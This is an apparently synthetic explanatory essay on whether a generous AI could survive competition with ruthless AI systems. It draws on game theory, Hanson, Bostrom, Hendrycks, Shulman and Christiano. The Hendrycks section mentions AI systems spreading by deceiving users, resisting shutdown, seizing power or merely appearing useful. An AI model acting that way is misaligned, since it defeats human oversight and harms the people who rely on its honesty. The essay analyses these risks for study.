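# Would a Generous AI Survive Competition with Less Scrupulous AI Systems?

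## The question and the ideas it rests on

A generous AI is one that uses some of its resources to help others, even though this leaves it with less for itself. The question is whether such a system could last among rivals that devote everything to winning. This is a version of an old question about goodness and power, and it has become practical because AI systems already compete and multiply. Lo and Zhao (2026) point out in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* that families of AI models replicate when companies deploy them or train new models on their outputs, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. If a behaviour leads to more copies or more resources, systems that behave that way become more common, even if none of them wants to reproduce. This process is called selection.

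In a simple example, two AI systems each own 100 units of resources (computing power, money, energy) and produce 10 units of output a year. The generous AI gives 1% of its output, 0.1 units, to people who can never repay it, and reinvests the other 9.9. Its rival reinvests all 10. A year later, the generous AI has 109.9 units and the rival has 110. Both are richer, but the generous AI's resource share (its fraction of everything the two compete for) has fallen from 50% to about 49.98%. A large part of the dispute is over how much this decline matters in a long competition.

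Economists have built models with the same structure. Lo and Zhao compare "aligned" systems, which use some of their resources to serve humans, with "self-directed" ones, which use everything to replicate. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, imagines AI farmers who grow hops and barley, trade to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to spend on expanding the farm. His simplest altruist sends at least half, far more than 1%.

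### Giving, cooperating and having scruples

The worst thing the rival in the example does is keep its output. An unscrupulous rival would also deceive or exploit others whenever it benefited from doing so, so the question also involves honesty and fair dealing, which have little to do with giving.

The 1% gift is unconditional, meaning that the AI gives it whether or not it gets anything back. The amount it gives up is steady and easy to predict. Conditional cooperation means helping those who help back, or who have a record of helping others, and withholding help from the rest. This also uses resources, though reciprocity may bring them back. Scruples are refusals to lie, steal or exploit. An AI loses nothing by refusing to lie until a lie would be profitable, and then it may lose a great deal. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines one company instructing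 its AI not to break the law while a less responsible company instructs its own not to get caught. The second AI may seldom break the law, but it has an option that the first lacks, and it does better when that option is worth using.

These kinds of conduct can occur separately or together. An AI could swindle its competitors to fund larger gifts, and an honest AI could give nothing to anyone. One type of AI farmer in Chassang's model shares beer unconditionally with humans, who send nothing back, but trades with other AI farmers only if they share too. So a finding that honest AI systems earn less would be evidence about scruples, but little evidence about whether the 1% gift would survive.

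A generous AI could also survive but stop giving. In Chassang's simulation, a short written constitution governs each farmer, and the farmer revises it after every round based on the results. Revisions aimed at better performance can weaken the principles about humans, merge them with growth goals, or crowd them out with practical advice about seeds. The farm then survives, but the humans get less beer. Similarly, the generous AI in the example might hold close to half of all resources after thirty years but have quietly cut its gift to zero. Giving could also continue without the original giver, if the system that takes over its resources starts giving too.

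### Two meanings of altruism

Biologists define altruism by its effect on fitness, the expected number of offspring, rather than by motive, as in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that an organism behaves altruistically when it raises the fitness of others and lowers its own. Sterile worker ants are the most extreme altruists in this sense, though they presumably intend nothing. For AI systems, the nearest thing to fitness is the number of copies a system leaves or the resources it gains.

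An AI that cares about its users, and wins more users because of it, has an altruistic motive but is not an altruist in the biologist's sense. An AI that cares about nobody is an altruist in that sense if it hands over 1%, even if it does so only because its developer coded the transfer. Hendrycks also uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, so an AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless often counts as behaving selfishly, whatever it intended. So even if selection favours AI systems that are selfish in the biologist's sense, it favours uncaring ones only if caring is a net disadvantage in competition.

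The encyclopedia also separates strong altruism, which lowers the actor's absolute fitness, from weak altruism, which lowers only its fitness relative to others. The 1% gift is strong altruism, since the donor ends the year with 109.9 units when it could have had 110. Suppose the generous AI instead published a technique that raised its own output by 10 units and its rival's by 20. That would be weak altruism, though many biologists would call it selfish because the actor gains. Such behaviour can spread in a large population whose members meet in random pairs, but in a contest between only two systems it lowers the actor's share of resources.

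If fitness is counted over a lifetime, help that the recipient later returns is not altruism in the strict biological sense, because the helper loses nothing overall. This excludes conditional cooperation that leaves the helper no worse off, whatever feelings motivate it. Some philosophers doubt that the biological concept is as free of psychology as it looks. *What, if Anything, Is Biological Altruism?* (2024) argues that the standard definitions presuppose a distinction between actor and recipient that biology may not support. In the 1% example, at least, it is clear who gives and who receives.

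### Three games

Most of the formal work on these questions uses a few simple games. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The table shows the payoffs to the player choosing the row, taken from New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

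Suppose two AI agents agree to swap data, and each can send either real data or junk. If both are honest, each gets 3, and if both cheat, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the honest agent gets 0. Cheating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, because it earns 5 instead of 3 against an honest partner and 1 instead of 0 against a cheat. But if both agents cheat for this reason, each gets 1 when it could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that any game has this structure, whatever the exact numbers, if the payoff for defecting alone exceeds the payoff for joint cooperation, which exceeds the payoff for joint defection, which exceeds the payoff for cooperating alone. It is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate.

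The donation game is another version of this conflict. A player can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. Let c be 1 and b be 3. If both players give, each loses 1 and receives 3, for a net gain of 2. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. If neither gives, both get 0. From highest to lowest, the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma. The 1% gift resembles half of a donation game, because the AI gives up c but b goes to people who make no move and are not in the contest.

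Public goods games extend the problem to groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, have in mind AI assistants built on large language models (LLMs) that share an online service, which slows down for everyone if too many of them use it heavily. In their version of the game, each player has one unit and either keeps it or puts it into a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. If three of four players contribute, the pot of 3 becomes 6 and each player receives 1.5. The fourth player, the free rider, also has the unit it kept, for a total of 2.5. If it had contributed, all four would have had 2, so by holding back it gains half a unit and each of the others loses half a unit.

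The larger the group, the less a player gets back from contributing. Each unit returns 2/n to the player who contributed it, where n is the number of players. That is half a unit in a group of four and less than a hundredth of a unit in a group of 256, the largest that Willis and colleagues used.

### How selection changes shares

A single round shows who earns more, but predicting how a population changes over many rounds requires a rule for how earnings affect each type's share of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the usual rule for a very large, well-mixed population, where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. A type's share in the next generation equals its present share multiplied by its own average payoff and divided by the average payoff of the whole population, so the share of any type that earns less than average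 shrinks.

Let x be the share of cooperators, g their average payoff and d the average payoff of defectors. When the steps are small, the rule becomes the replicator equation:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g − d)

In words, the cooperators' share rises or falls in proportion to the payoff gap between the two types, and it moves fastest when the population is evenly mixed. (The encyclopedia's version also divides by the population's average payoff, which affects the speed of change and leaves the direction alone.)

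If half the players cooperate and half defect in the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperators average 1.5, defectors average 3, and the population averages 2.25. Cooperators fall from 50% of the population to 33% in one generation and to about 18% in the next. They decline this fast because the players get nothing from outside the game. If every player also received 100 units from elsewhere, cooperators would fall only from 50% to 49.6% in the first generation. The 1% example is much closer to this slower decline.

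The donation game shows most clearly why unconditional cooperators lose. In a well-mixed population a fraction x of the partners that anyone meets will be givers, so the average payoffs are:

- for cooperators, g = bx − c
- for defectors, d = bx

The gap g − d is −c for every x, so the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x). This is negative as long as both types are present, so the cooperators' share x falls towards zero. The benefit b does not affect this result, because gifts reach givers and non-givers alike. Giving a cure for a disease and giving a bag of sweets have the same effect on the giver's prospects if c is the same for both. The population as a whole gets poorer as x falls, since its average payoff is (b − c)x.

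All this assumes that competitors meet at random. If givers meet other givers more often than chance would predict, they receive more of the benefit, and b matters again. When the gift goes to outsiders, the giver's payoff is −c and the rival's is 0 regardless of who meets whom, because no competitor receives anything. Chassang notes that sharing with humans slows the growth even of a population made up entirely of sharers, so he thinks the norm is harder to sustain than the mutual help that holds human groups together. Lo and Zhao find a similar difficulty even when people give something back. If humans who are better off support all AI systems equally, the giver bears the cost while its rivals share the return.

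Theorists also need a way to say that a population can hold its ground. The biologist John Maynard Smith supplied the standard one: a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that has adopted it can resist a small number of newcomers who play anything else. Write E(S, M) for the payoff to a player of strategy S who meets a player of strategy M. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of two conditions holds:

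- E(S, S) > E(M, S), so the newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other; or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M), so the newcomer does equally well against residents but worse than they do when the opponent is another newcomer.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is evolutionarily stable because defectors earn 1 against each other, while a lone cooperator among them earns 0. Unconditional cooperation is not stable, since a lone defector among cooperators earns 5, more than the 3 they earn against each other. A stable strategy can still leave a population worse off, as defectors earn only a third of what cooperators would. The definition also doesn't cover a large influx of newcomers, which can overturn a population that would have resisted a few.

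### Four views

Writers who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about the generous AI, and their positions fall roughly into four.

- Competition eliminates generosity, because whatever a system gives away it cannot reinvest, and rivals that give nothing will in time displace it.
- A patient generous AI can keep pace, because it can copy any rival's way of gaining resources and put off most of its giving until the contest has cooled (the claim that such copying is always possible goes by the name of the strategy-stealing assumption).
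- Generosity can repay its cost, because other AI systems and people may favour those that help.
- Generosity survives only if something limits competition, a view towards which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith leaned in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, at least where the rivals are "locusts", agents that value expansion and consumption for their own sake.

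## The case that competition eliminates generosity

In the example of the 1% gift, the generous AI's share of resources fell by about 0.02 percentage points in the first year. If each system kept growing at its first-year rate, the generous AI would hold 47.7% of all resources after 100 years, 28.7% after 1,000 and about 0.01% after 10,000. It would be much richer by then and give larger gifts, but the rival would own almost everything. Those who think competition eliminates generosity expect contests to last long enough, or move fast enough, for small differences in growth like this one to decide the outcome. They first made this argument about space colonists and human minds running on computers, and later about AI systems.

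### Colonists who spend everything on speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of colonists spreading through space from one origin. The economist Robin Hanson wanted to know what a region would look like long after the wave had passed, and whether that could explain why astronomers see no aliens. In the model, a "seed", a craft that can start a colony, lands at an "oasis" such as a star. The colony grows for a while and then launches its own seeds towards oases farther out. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many seeds on the way.

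The model rests on a few assumptions:

- Colonists differ in their values, or their values can change, and each colony is free to act on its own.
- Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so the first to arrive takes them. Hanson thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against craft moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.
- The wave travels for long enough, before it meets another, that selection determines who is at the front.
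- Technology has stopped improving.

Some colonists may prefer to settle down, but they fall behind, so the lineages with the highest average speed end up at the front. This happens even if no colonist wants to win a race.

Let R be the resources a colony has available for seeds when it launches them, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the flight. The average number that survive is then:

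G = R / (C × A)

If each generation advances a distance x in time T, the colonists at the front are those whose strategy maximizes x/T while keeping G at 1 or above, because a lineage with G below 1 dies out.

Hanson's first result is that G at the front is exactly 1. Suppose G were 2, so that two seeds survived from each colony. The lineage would double every generation, and some of its members could launch a little sooner, from a smaller colony, or fly a little farther at greater risk. They would leave fewer descendants than their cousins, but those descendants would reach the next oases first. This holds whenever G is above 1, so the colonists at the front eventually convert their whole surplus into speed, however small the gain. A colony might launch a million seeds so that one could start the next colony.

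If seeds face a constant risk per unit of distance, and A of them must set out for one to survive, making them twice as hardy reduces that number to the square root of A. For example, a million hardier seeds could replace a trillion plain ones. Colonists at the front would therefore put up to a million times as many resources into each hardier seed.

The model has no generous colonists, but adding them is simple. Suppose a lineage gives away 1% of R in every generation and otherwise follows the same strategy as the colonists at the front. It launches 1% fewer seeds, so G falls from 1 to 0.99. After 100 generations it has 37% as many colonies at the front as it began with, and after 1,000 generations about 0.004%. It could keep its numbers up by travelling more slowly, but then others would reach the empty oases first.

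The number of generations therefore matters a great deal. Hanson's colonists make many short hops. *Space races* contrasts his model with long-range settlement, where colonists use limited resources and selection has few generations in which to act. Over ten generations, the lineage that gave away 1% would still keep 90% of its numbers.

Hanson expects the wave of colonists to leave behind most resources that yield their value slowly, because these are no use to colonists in a hurry. He compares the wave to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. He allows that slower waves with quite different preferences might follow and use what remained, though he hardly models them. A generous civilisation might therefore still find a place behind the front, but it would get nothing that the front could use. Some critics also reply that colonists who care about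 the distant future could race just as hard and be generous later.

### Agents that keep something for a good life

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied similar reasoning to how future minds would live. He imagines that people can upload themselves, which means running as software reconstructed from a scan of the brain. An upload can copy itself almost at once. Some uploads make many copies and hand over one mental function after another to specialised modules, buying arithmetic from one supplier and decisions about their goals from another. Others prefer to do their own thinking, but they are less efficient and lose ground. In the end there may be great wealth and technology but nobody conscious to enjoy them.

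In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only dull, intense work, because time spent on friendship, art, games or love adds nothing to output. Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and such interests "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for flourishing. They devote resources mostly to their own lives, whereas the generous AI devotes them to other people's. If neither use brings in more resources, selection works against both in the same way.

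One objection is that living conditions have improved over the last two hundred years even though people kept competing. Bostrom attributes this to human desires being out of date and human reproduction being slow. Few people try to have as many descendants as they can, and those who do must wait nine months for a child and many years for it to grow up. Economies have therefore grown faster than populations, leaving a surplus to spend on other things. Uploads and AI systems have neither limit. If they could copy themselves freely, their numbers might double in days and keep growing until the average income was too low to pay for further copies.

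Bostrom considers display as an evolutionary explanation for why people dance and tell jokes. Out-of-date desires don't explain it, he says, because our Stone Age ancestors already did many such things. A peacock's tail is useless for finding food, but only a fit bird can grow and carry one, so it persists as a signal that is hard to fake. Giving away valuable resources might survive for the same reason. Bostrom doubts that future minds would need such signals, since an auditor could inspect a system directly and certify its qualities using far fewer resources.

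Bostrom describes two ways eudaemonic agents could be outcompeted. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. The 1% example is a case of the second. The difference is large for the people who receive the gift, because a giver with a tiny share of an enormous economy can still give a lot. Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because rivals would take resources that could have supported good lives. He also doubts that a small group of eudaemonic agents could stop much more powerful neighbours from seizing its property.

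In his view, secure property and free markets would not be enough to prevent this. Powerful rivals could steal, or get governments to pass laws in their favour, and even perfect enforcement of existing rights would leave unclaimed territory to whoever expanded fastest. The values of the eudaemonic agents could also drift, and more of them could become pure competitors than the reverse. Even if everyone wants eudaemonic life to continue, each person may leave it to others to support, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

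Keeping ruthless agents from ever appearing looks no easier. Error-correcting codes could stop accidental copying mistakes, but a mind can also change as it learns or acquires new abilities. Some people alive now would also willingly give up leisure to multiply, and Bostrom's argument requires only a small minority of such agents at the start. A single country could tax them and subsidise the others, but it would then fall behind countries that did not. Governments might foresee this and drop the subsidy before any rival overtook them. Similarly, a generous AI that expected to lose might cut its gifts well before it had lost much.

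Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep evolution under control permanently. A singleton is a single decision-making order at the highest level, with no outside competitors, and it could be anything from a world government to a stable alliance. He does not predict that the bad scenarios will happen, and he sees no strong reason to assume either that they are the default or that they aren't. He is arguing against the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing things worth having.

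### Any value that can be traded away

The widely read 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" describes the pattern in its most general form, naming it after the god to whom worshippers sacrificed children in return for victory in war. Competitors strive for something, such as profit, votes, territory or offspring. One of them finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else it values. That competitor pulls ahead, and the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Eventually they are all in roughly the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they gave up.

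In one of the essay's examples, a factory owner would like to pay better wages but sells at almost no profit. Higher wages would mean higher prices, and customers would go elsewhere. Even if every owner in the industry felt the same way, wages would stay low unless each could be sure that the others would raise theirs, so an observer can infer very little from low wages about what the owners want.

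This gives the view its widest reach, because the argument no longer depends on space travel or uploading. It also raises the question of why so much that is good has survived. The essay gives four reasons:

- There may be resources to spare, so that competitors can afford some waste.
- Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, since a starved worker produces little.
- The competition may reward what people want, as when a firm has to please its customers and attract workers.
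- People can coordinate, through laws, customs or shared institutions.

The essay argues that technology tends to weaken the first three. Agents that can copy themselves soon use up spare resources, and a machine that needs no food or sleep removes the physical limit. A coffee plantation treats its pickers tolerably while it needs them, but it can dismiss them all once a robot picks more cheaply.

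The third reason is the most important one for today's AI companies. Buyers pay for helpful systems, so competition rewards helpfulness to buyers. It gives no similar protection to people who are neither customers nor workers, and these are the people who receive an unconditional gift. If an AI system gives 1% of its output to strangers, its paying users may want that 1% for themselves.

The essay gives examples but no model, so it provides no estimate of how quickly a value would disappear or how large an advantage the sacrifice must bring. One of its examples, a Christian movement whose members try to have very large families, is evidence against its argument. Members calculate that their descendants could make up half the population within three generations, but according to the movement's own literature, about 80% of very religious children leave their church as adults. Values also spread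 by persuasion, and a group can multiply quickly and still fail to pass on its distinctive values.

### From competing firms to selfish AI systems

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety turned these ideas into an explicit argument about AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Its two main premises are that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He bases the first on the work of the biologist Richard Lewontin, who identified three conditions under which a population evolves, none of which requires genes.

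The first condition is variation. Hendrycks expects many AI systems to exist at once, because armies, companies and private users want different things and because a group of varied systems makes better decisions than a single system. The second is retention, which requires later systems to resemble earlier ones, though not to copy them exactly. Developers meet this condition when they modify an existing model, reuse its design or training data, or train a new model to imitate an old one. The third is differential fitness, which means that some variants spread more than others, as happens when buyers prefer one product and competitors imitate it.

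If all three hold, some selection must occur, but its strength compared with deliberate human design remains open. Hendrycks expects selection to be strong where competition is fierce, systems are varied and change is rapid. Its effect depends on the number of generations, and he suggests that several AI generations could fit into minutes. At that rate, the 10,000 rounds that ruined the 1% giver might not take long.

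He finds a precedent in the history of the field. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning because it performed better, even though these systems learn from data and nobody fully understands how they reach their answers. This shift is good evidence that developers under pressure will trade transparency for performance, but much weaker evidence about generosity, because it did not replace generous systems with less generous ones.

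Hendrycks supports the second premise with Maynard Smith's point that a population of altruists is not evolutionarily stable. He adds that AI systems could spread by deceiving their users, resisting shutdown or acquiring power. His list of traits that help a system spread includes being useful, but also merely appearing useful.

Hendrycks concludes that even if some developers build altruistic systems, "others will build less altruistic agents who will outcompete the altruistic ones." To show what it would take to avoid this, he tells a story about a laboratory called OpenMind. It discovers how to build human-level AI, makes its systems reliably good, and sells them so cheaply that nobody else bothers to develop a rival. Its researchers also remain trustworthy after gaining this power. Hendrycks considers this story highly improbable. Without such a monopoly, he thinks, solving the technical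 problem of making one AI good would not solve the competitive problem.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" broadly. It counts an AI as behaving selfishly if it helps people develop more intelligent systems that are harder to interpret, since this reduces human control. Such an AI might still give away 1% of its output. To conclude that this giving will disappear, one has to show specifically that giving makes a system spread less, not just that selection favours selfishness in this broad sense.

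### Why biological altruism would not protect humans

Altruism is common in nature, so Hendrycks has to explain why the mechanisms that sustain it there would not sustain it in AI systems. He thinks the main ones could make AI systems kind to one another without making them kind to humans.

Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, relatedness times the benefit to the recipient must exceed the cost to the helper. If the cost is 1 and the benefit is 3, relatedness must be above one third, so the rule favours helping full siblings (one half) but not first cousins (one eighth). (The paper reverses the inequality, but its argument needs the correct version.) A human and an AI share almost none of the information that the AI would pass on, so helping humans does little to spread it. Other AI systems may share nearly all of it. Hendrycks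 notes that people are far more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and that this has done little to protect cows.

Reciprocity fails for a different reason. Direct reciprocity is help that the recipient later returns, and indirect reciprocity is help that earns a good reputation, which brings help from others. Both can make it worthwhile for a selfish agent to cooperate, but only with a partner who has something to offer. Hendrycks expects humans to have less and less to offer as AI systems surpass them. As an analogy, he says that people rarely cooperate with ravens. In lecture slides also called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he applies the same reasoning to trade, which benefits both sides only while each has something the other wants.

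Under group selection, groups of cooperators do better than groups of selfish individuals. But Hendrycks argues that a group of AI systems that included humans would lose to a group without them, unless the humans contributed something. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, help members of their own troop but attack neighbouring troops mercilessly.

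Hendrycks says a very intelligent AI's moral reasoning would protect humans only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems would act on them. Even an AI that discovered such truths and acted on them would have to compete with systems that did not.

His case is strongest against unconditional giving to humans who can offer nothing in return. It doesn't rule out conditional cooperation among AI systems, which he thinks could well emerge. It is also weaker while humans own the computers, pay the bills and decide which models to run, because they still have a great deal to offer.

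### What the argument needs

Five conditions have to hold together for competition to eliminate generosity.

- Generosity has a real cost. The gift must use resources that would otherwise have helped the giver compete. If an AI gives away something it could not have used, such as spare computing time that nobody would buy, its rivals gain nothing by keeping theirs.
- The cost falls during the contest. In Hanson's model every generation at the front needs its whole surplus for the next launch. An AI that postponed its gifts until the contest was over would lose no ground in the meantime.
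- Nothing repays the cost. Customers, allies, regulators or other AI systems might favour a generous system by enough to make up for what it gives away. Bostrom's doubts about signalling and Hendrycks's about reciprocity are both attempts to rule this out.
- AI values vary and are inherited. Some systems must be less generous than others, and their successors must tend to be less generous too. If every system had the same values and passed them on exactly, there would be nothing for selection to choose between. Critics also question whether the way companies train and choose AI models resembles natural selection closely enough.
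- No one stops the contest. Bostrom thinks a singleton could, and Hendrycks urges companies and countries to cooperate to end the competitive pressure. Hanson (2008), returning to the subject of space colonists, writes that the mix of personalities that prevails will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

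## The case that a patient generous AI can keep pace

A generous AI falls behind because it gives resources away while it is still competing. It could instead save everything, expand as fast as its rival, and start giving once there was little left to win. People who hold this view accept that selection works against early giving, but they think an AI with good values can foresee this and wait. Some add that selection favors patience itself.

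### What a gift costs over many doublings

Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. The rival reinvests all its output and grows at a rate g. The generous AI gives away a fraction s of its output, so it grows at the slower rate (1 − s)g. After a time t, the ratio of its resources to the rival's is:

e^((1 − s)gt) / e^(gt) = e^(−sgt)

If the rival has doubled n times by then, e^(gt) equals 2^n, and the ratio becomes:

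2^(−sn)

A giver falls behind by the same amount with each doubling of resources, whether that doubling takes a week or ten years, so the outcome depends on how many doublings the contest lasts.

Physics limits the number of doublings. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's whole output is nearly 20 trillion times greater, or about 44 doublings away. After 44 doublings, an AI that gives 1% has 2^(−0.44), or 74%, of what its rival has, which is 42% of the total. An AI that gives 10% has under 5% of the total, and one that waits until then to give has half. Growth of 10% a year for 10,000 years, which would ruin a 1% giver, is physically impossible because it would multiply everyone's resources by about 10^414, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. This limit applies only to growth. Shares can keep shifting after the economy stops growing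 if buyers keep switching from one AI model to another.

The loss is much smaller if the gift is a fixed amount. Feeding a given number of people costs roughly the same every year, however rich the giver becomes. Let the generous AI start with resources R₀ and give a units a year. Its resources R then grow at gR − a, which gives:

R(t) = a/g + (R₀ − a/g)e^(gt)

Over time, the ratio of the AI's resources to the rival's approaches 1 − a/(gR₀). Since gR₀ is the AI's initial output, a gift that starts at 1% of output leaves the AI at most 1% behind the rival, however long the contest lasts.

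The table compares these ways of giving. The last column covers the case in which growth continues for about 70 more doublings, until the two systems use the output of ten billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars like the Sun.

| How the AI gives | Share after 44 doublings | Share after 114 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of output throughout | 42% | 31% |
| 10% of output throughout | 4.5% | 0.04% |
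| Fixed amount, 1% of output at the start | 49.7% | 49.7% |
| Fixed amount, 10% of output at the start | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Nothing until the end | 50% | 50% |

### Eudaimonians against Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, applied the idea of waiting to the kind of space race that Hanson had modelled. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations starting to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the two would split the universe almost evenly, which would be about half as good as the Eudaimonians having all of it.

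His Eudaimonians race almost as fast as they can to the most distant galaxies they can reach, and spend resources on welfare only after they arrive. Both sides send out self-replicating probes, much like Hanson's seeds. The only addition to the Eudaimonian probes is an instruction to produce welfare after the race. This instruction could specify what to produce, or tell the probes to obey later orders from behind the frontier.

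Shulman estimated that this would slow them down by about one part in a trillion. Any probe that can cross between galaxies and build an industry on arrival already needs an AI, astronomical records and a vast technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The extra instruction might add one part in a billion to that, and the data store is only a small part of a probe that also carries engines, fuel, factories and shielding. By the time the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind, a distance light covers in about four days. Chance differences in the distances between stars, or a few meteorite impacts, would matter far more.

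This penalty matters little because the universe is expanding. The farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes, so probes can only reach galaxies within a few billion light years. Over that distance, a difference of one part in a trillion doesn't add up to a significant advantage. If unclaimed resources were endless in every direction, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones and take almost everything beyond them.

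The plan also depends on the instruction surviving billions of years of copying. Living things make copying errors in every generation, but computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ. Shulman expected this to make meaningful mutations many orders of magnitude rarer than in animals.

The Locusts might still gain an advantage by being more wasteful. Those behind the frontier would burn whatever they held for the slightest gain in speed, for example by dismantling whole solar systems to build rockets with a minute chance of catching up. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians would do the same at first, whenever going faster would win more resources than it burned. They would cut back as the universe filled up and there was less left to win, and they would have no reason to burn the last places they settled. This is the least secure step in his argument, because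 the Locusts never weigh a gain in speed against the resources it burns. Carlsmith thinks copying the Locusts could fail here.

Hanson largely agreed with Shulman. He thought a civilisation that controlled a large part of the frontier at the start could control a large part of the unburned resources at the end, but only if it first competed as aggressively as everyone else. It could use its oases only after they had fallen too far behind the frontier to make much difference there, which Hanson thought would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. In either version, patience only preserves a civilisation's initial share, so one that starts with 1% of the frontier can expect to end with about 1%.

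Another commenter doubted that anyone would pay for probes that did nothing for their builders. Shulman thought it would be harder to find backers for the Locusts. Launching the first probes would take a huge effort from a whole society, and few people would support a machine that only makes more of itself. Probes with a purpose could help defend their home, send back scientific information, or eventually create something their builders valued.

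### Copying the rival's strategy

In noughts and crosses and many similar games, an extra move never hurts. Mathematicians use this fact in the strategy-stealing argument, a proof that the second player cannot have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, and both players would win, which is impossible.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, borrowed the name for a much more general idea. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) supposes that whatever an AI with bad values does to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could do something analogous and capture a similar amount of "flexible influence". This is influence, such as money or computing power, that its owner can later use for any purpose.

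The group has to be of similar size because copying a strategy does not make up for starting with fewer resources. Suppose a ruthless AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people with good values control the other 99%. Those people could divide into 99 groups, each with 1%. If every group can do as well as the AI, each should expect to end up with as much as the AI, and together they should keep about 99%.

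Christiano meant this as a premise for other arguments, and he did not think it always held. *The strategy-stealing assumption* describes eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be able to build smart AI systems but not choose what those systems want. If every smart AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, but people with other goals could not copy it. A generous AI would face the same difficulty in designing its own successor. The paper also lists the drift of values from one generation to the next.

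Caring about the near future is a further handicap. People who spend most of their resources on the next few decades have less left for later than an AI that cares only about the distant future. Christiano expected this to give the AI a one-time advantage, after which copying would work as before. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that a one-time loss could still deprive people of much of what the universe has to offer. For example, if the generous AI spent half its resources before it learned to wait, and its rivals spent none, its share would drop from a half to a third and stay there.

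Dai also doubted that people could copy strategies too subtle for them to understand, especially if their AI assistants respected their mistakes. Christiano answered that an owner would not have to understand the strategy. The owner could ask for flexible influence and continued control over it, and the assistant, having learned from a smarter AI, would know as much as its rivals about which resources were worth having. But in the same discussion, Christiano said his list of failures should probably include one where people might hand their resources to an AI with bad values because it seemed like a good idea at the time. These problems mainly affect humans who compete through AI systems. An AI that acts for itself and is as capable as its rival avoids most of them.

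The strategy-stealing assumption is much less help to an AI with scruples. If the rival's best strategy is fraud, an honest AI cannot copy it. It can delay giving until the contest is over, but it cannot lie in the meantime and still be honest. So even if strategy-stealing works perfectly for giving, honesty might still put an AI at a competitive disadvantage.

### Why savers might end up with most of the wealth

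In 2013 Christiano made a stronger claim, that patient altruists could gain ground on most competitors. He argued that evolution does not favour self-interest as such, because anybody who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has grounds to survive, acquire resources and defend them. If one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself, both will start by gathering resources. The first will put off making people happy rather than let the second expand unchecked.

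He thought selection favours patience, because investors who are willing to wait earn higher returns and eventually hold much of the wealth. He therefore expected the people with the most influence in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then, and desires about one's own near future to lose influence. He also thought that people's long-term preferences tend to resemble the moral views they profess.

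Christiano recognised that history does not look like this and gave two explanations. Animals rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution could make them spread only by giving them immediate drives. Humans can plan, but they pass on their values unreliably. Children grow up with values of their own, and a foundation has to hire from the general population, so its staff's views gradually replace the founder's. An AI that could plan far ahead and choose its successors' values would face neither obstacle.

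If a selfish rival spends 5% of its output on its own pleasures and the generous AI saves everything, the formula for shares gives the generous AI 82% of the total after 44 doublings. But an unscrupulous AI that puts everything into winning would also save everything, and against such a rival patience can at most keep the generous AI from losing share.

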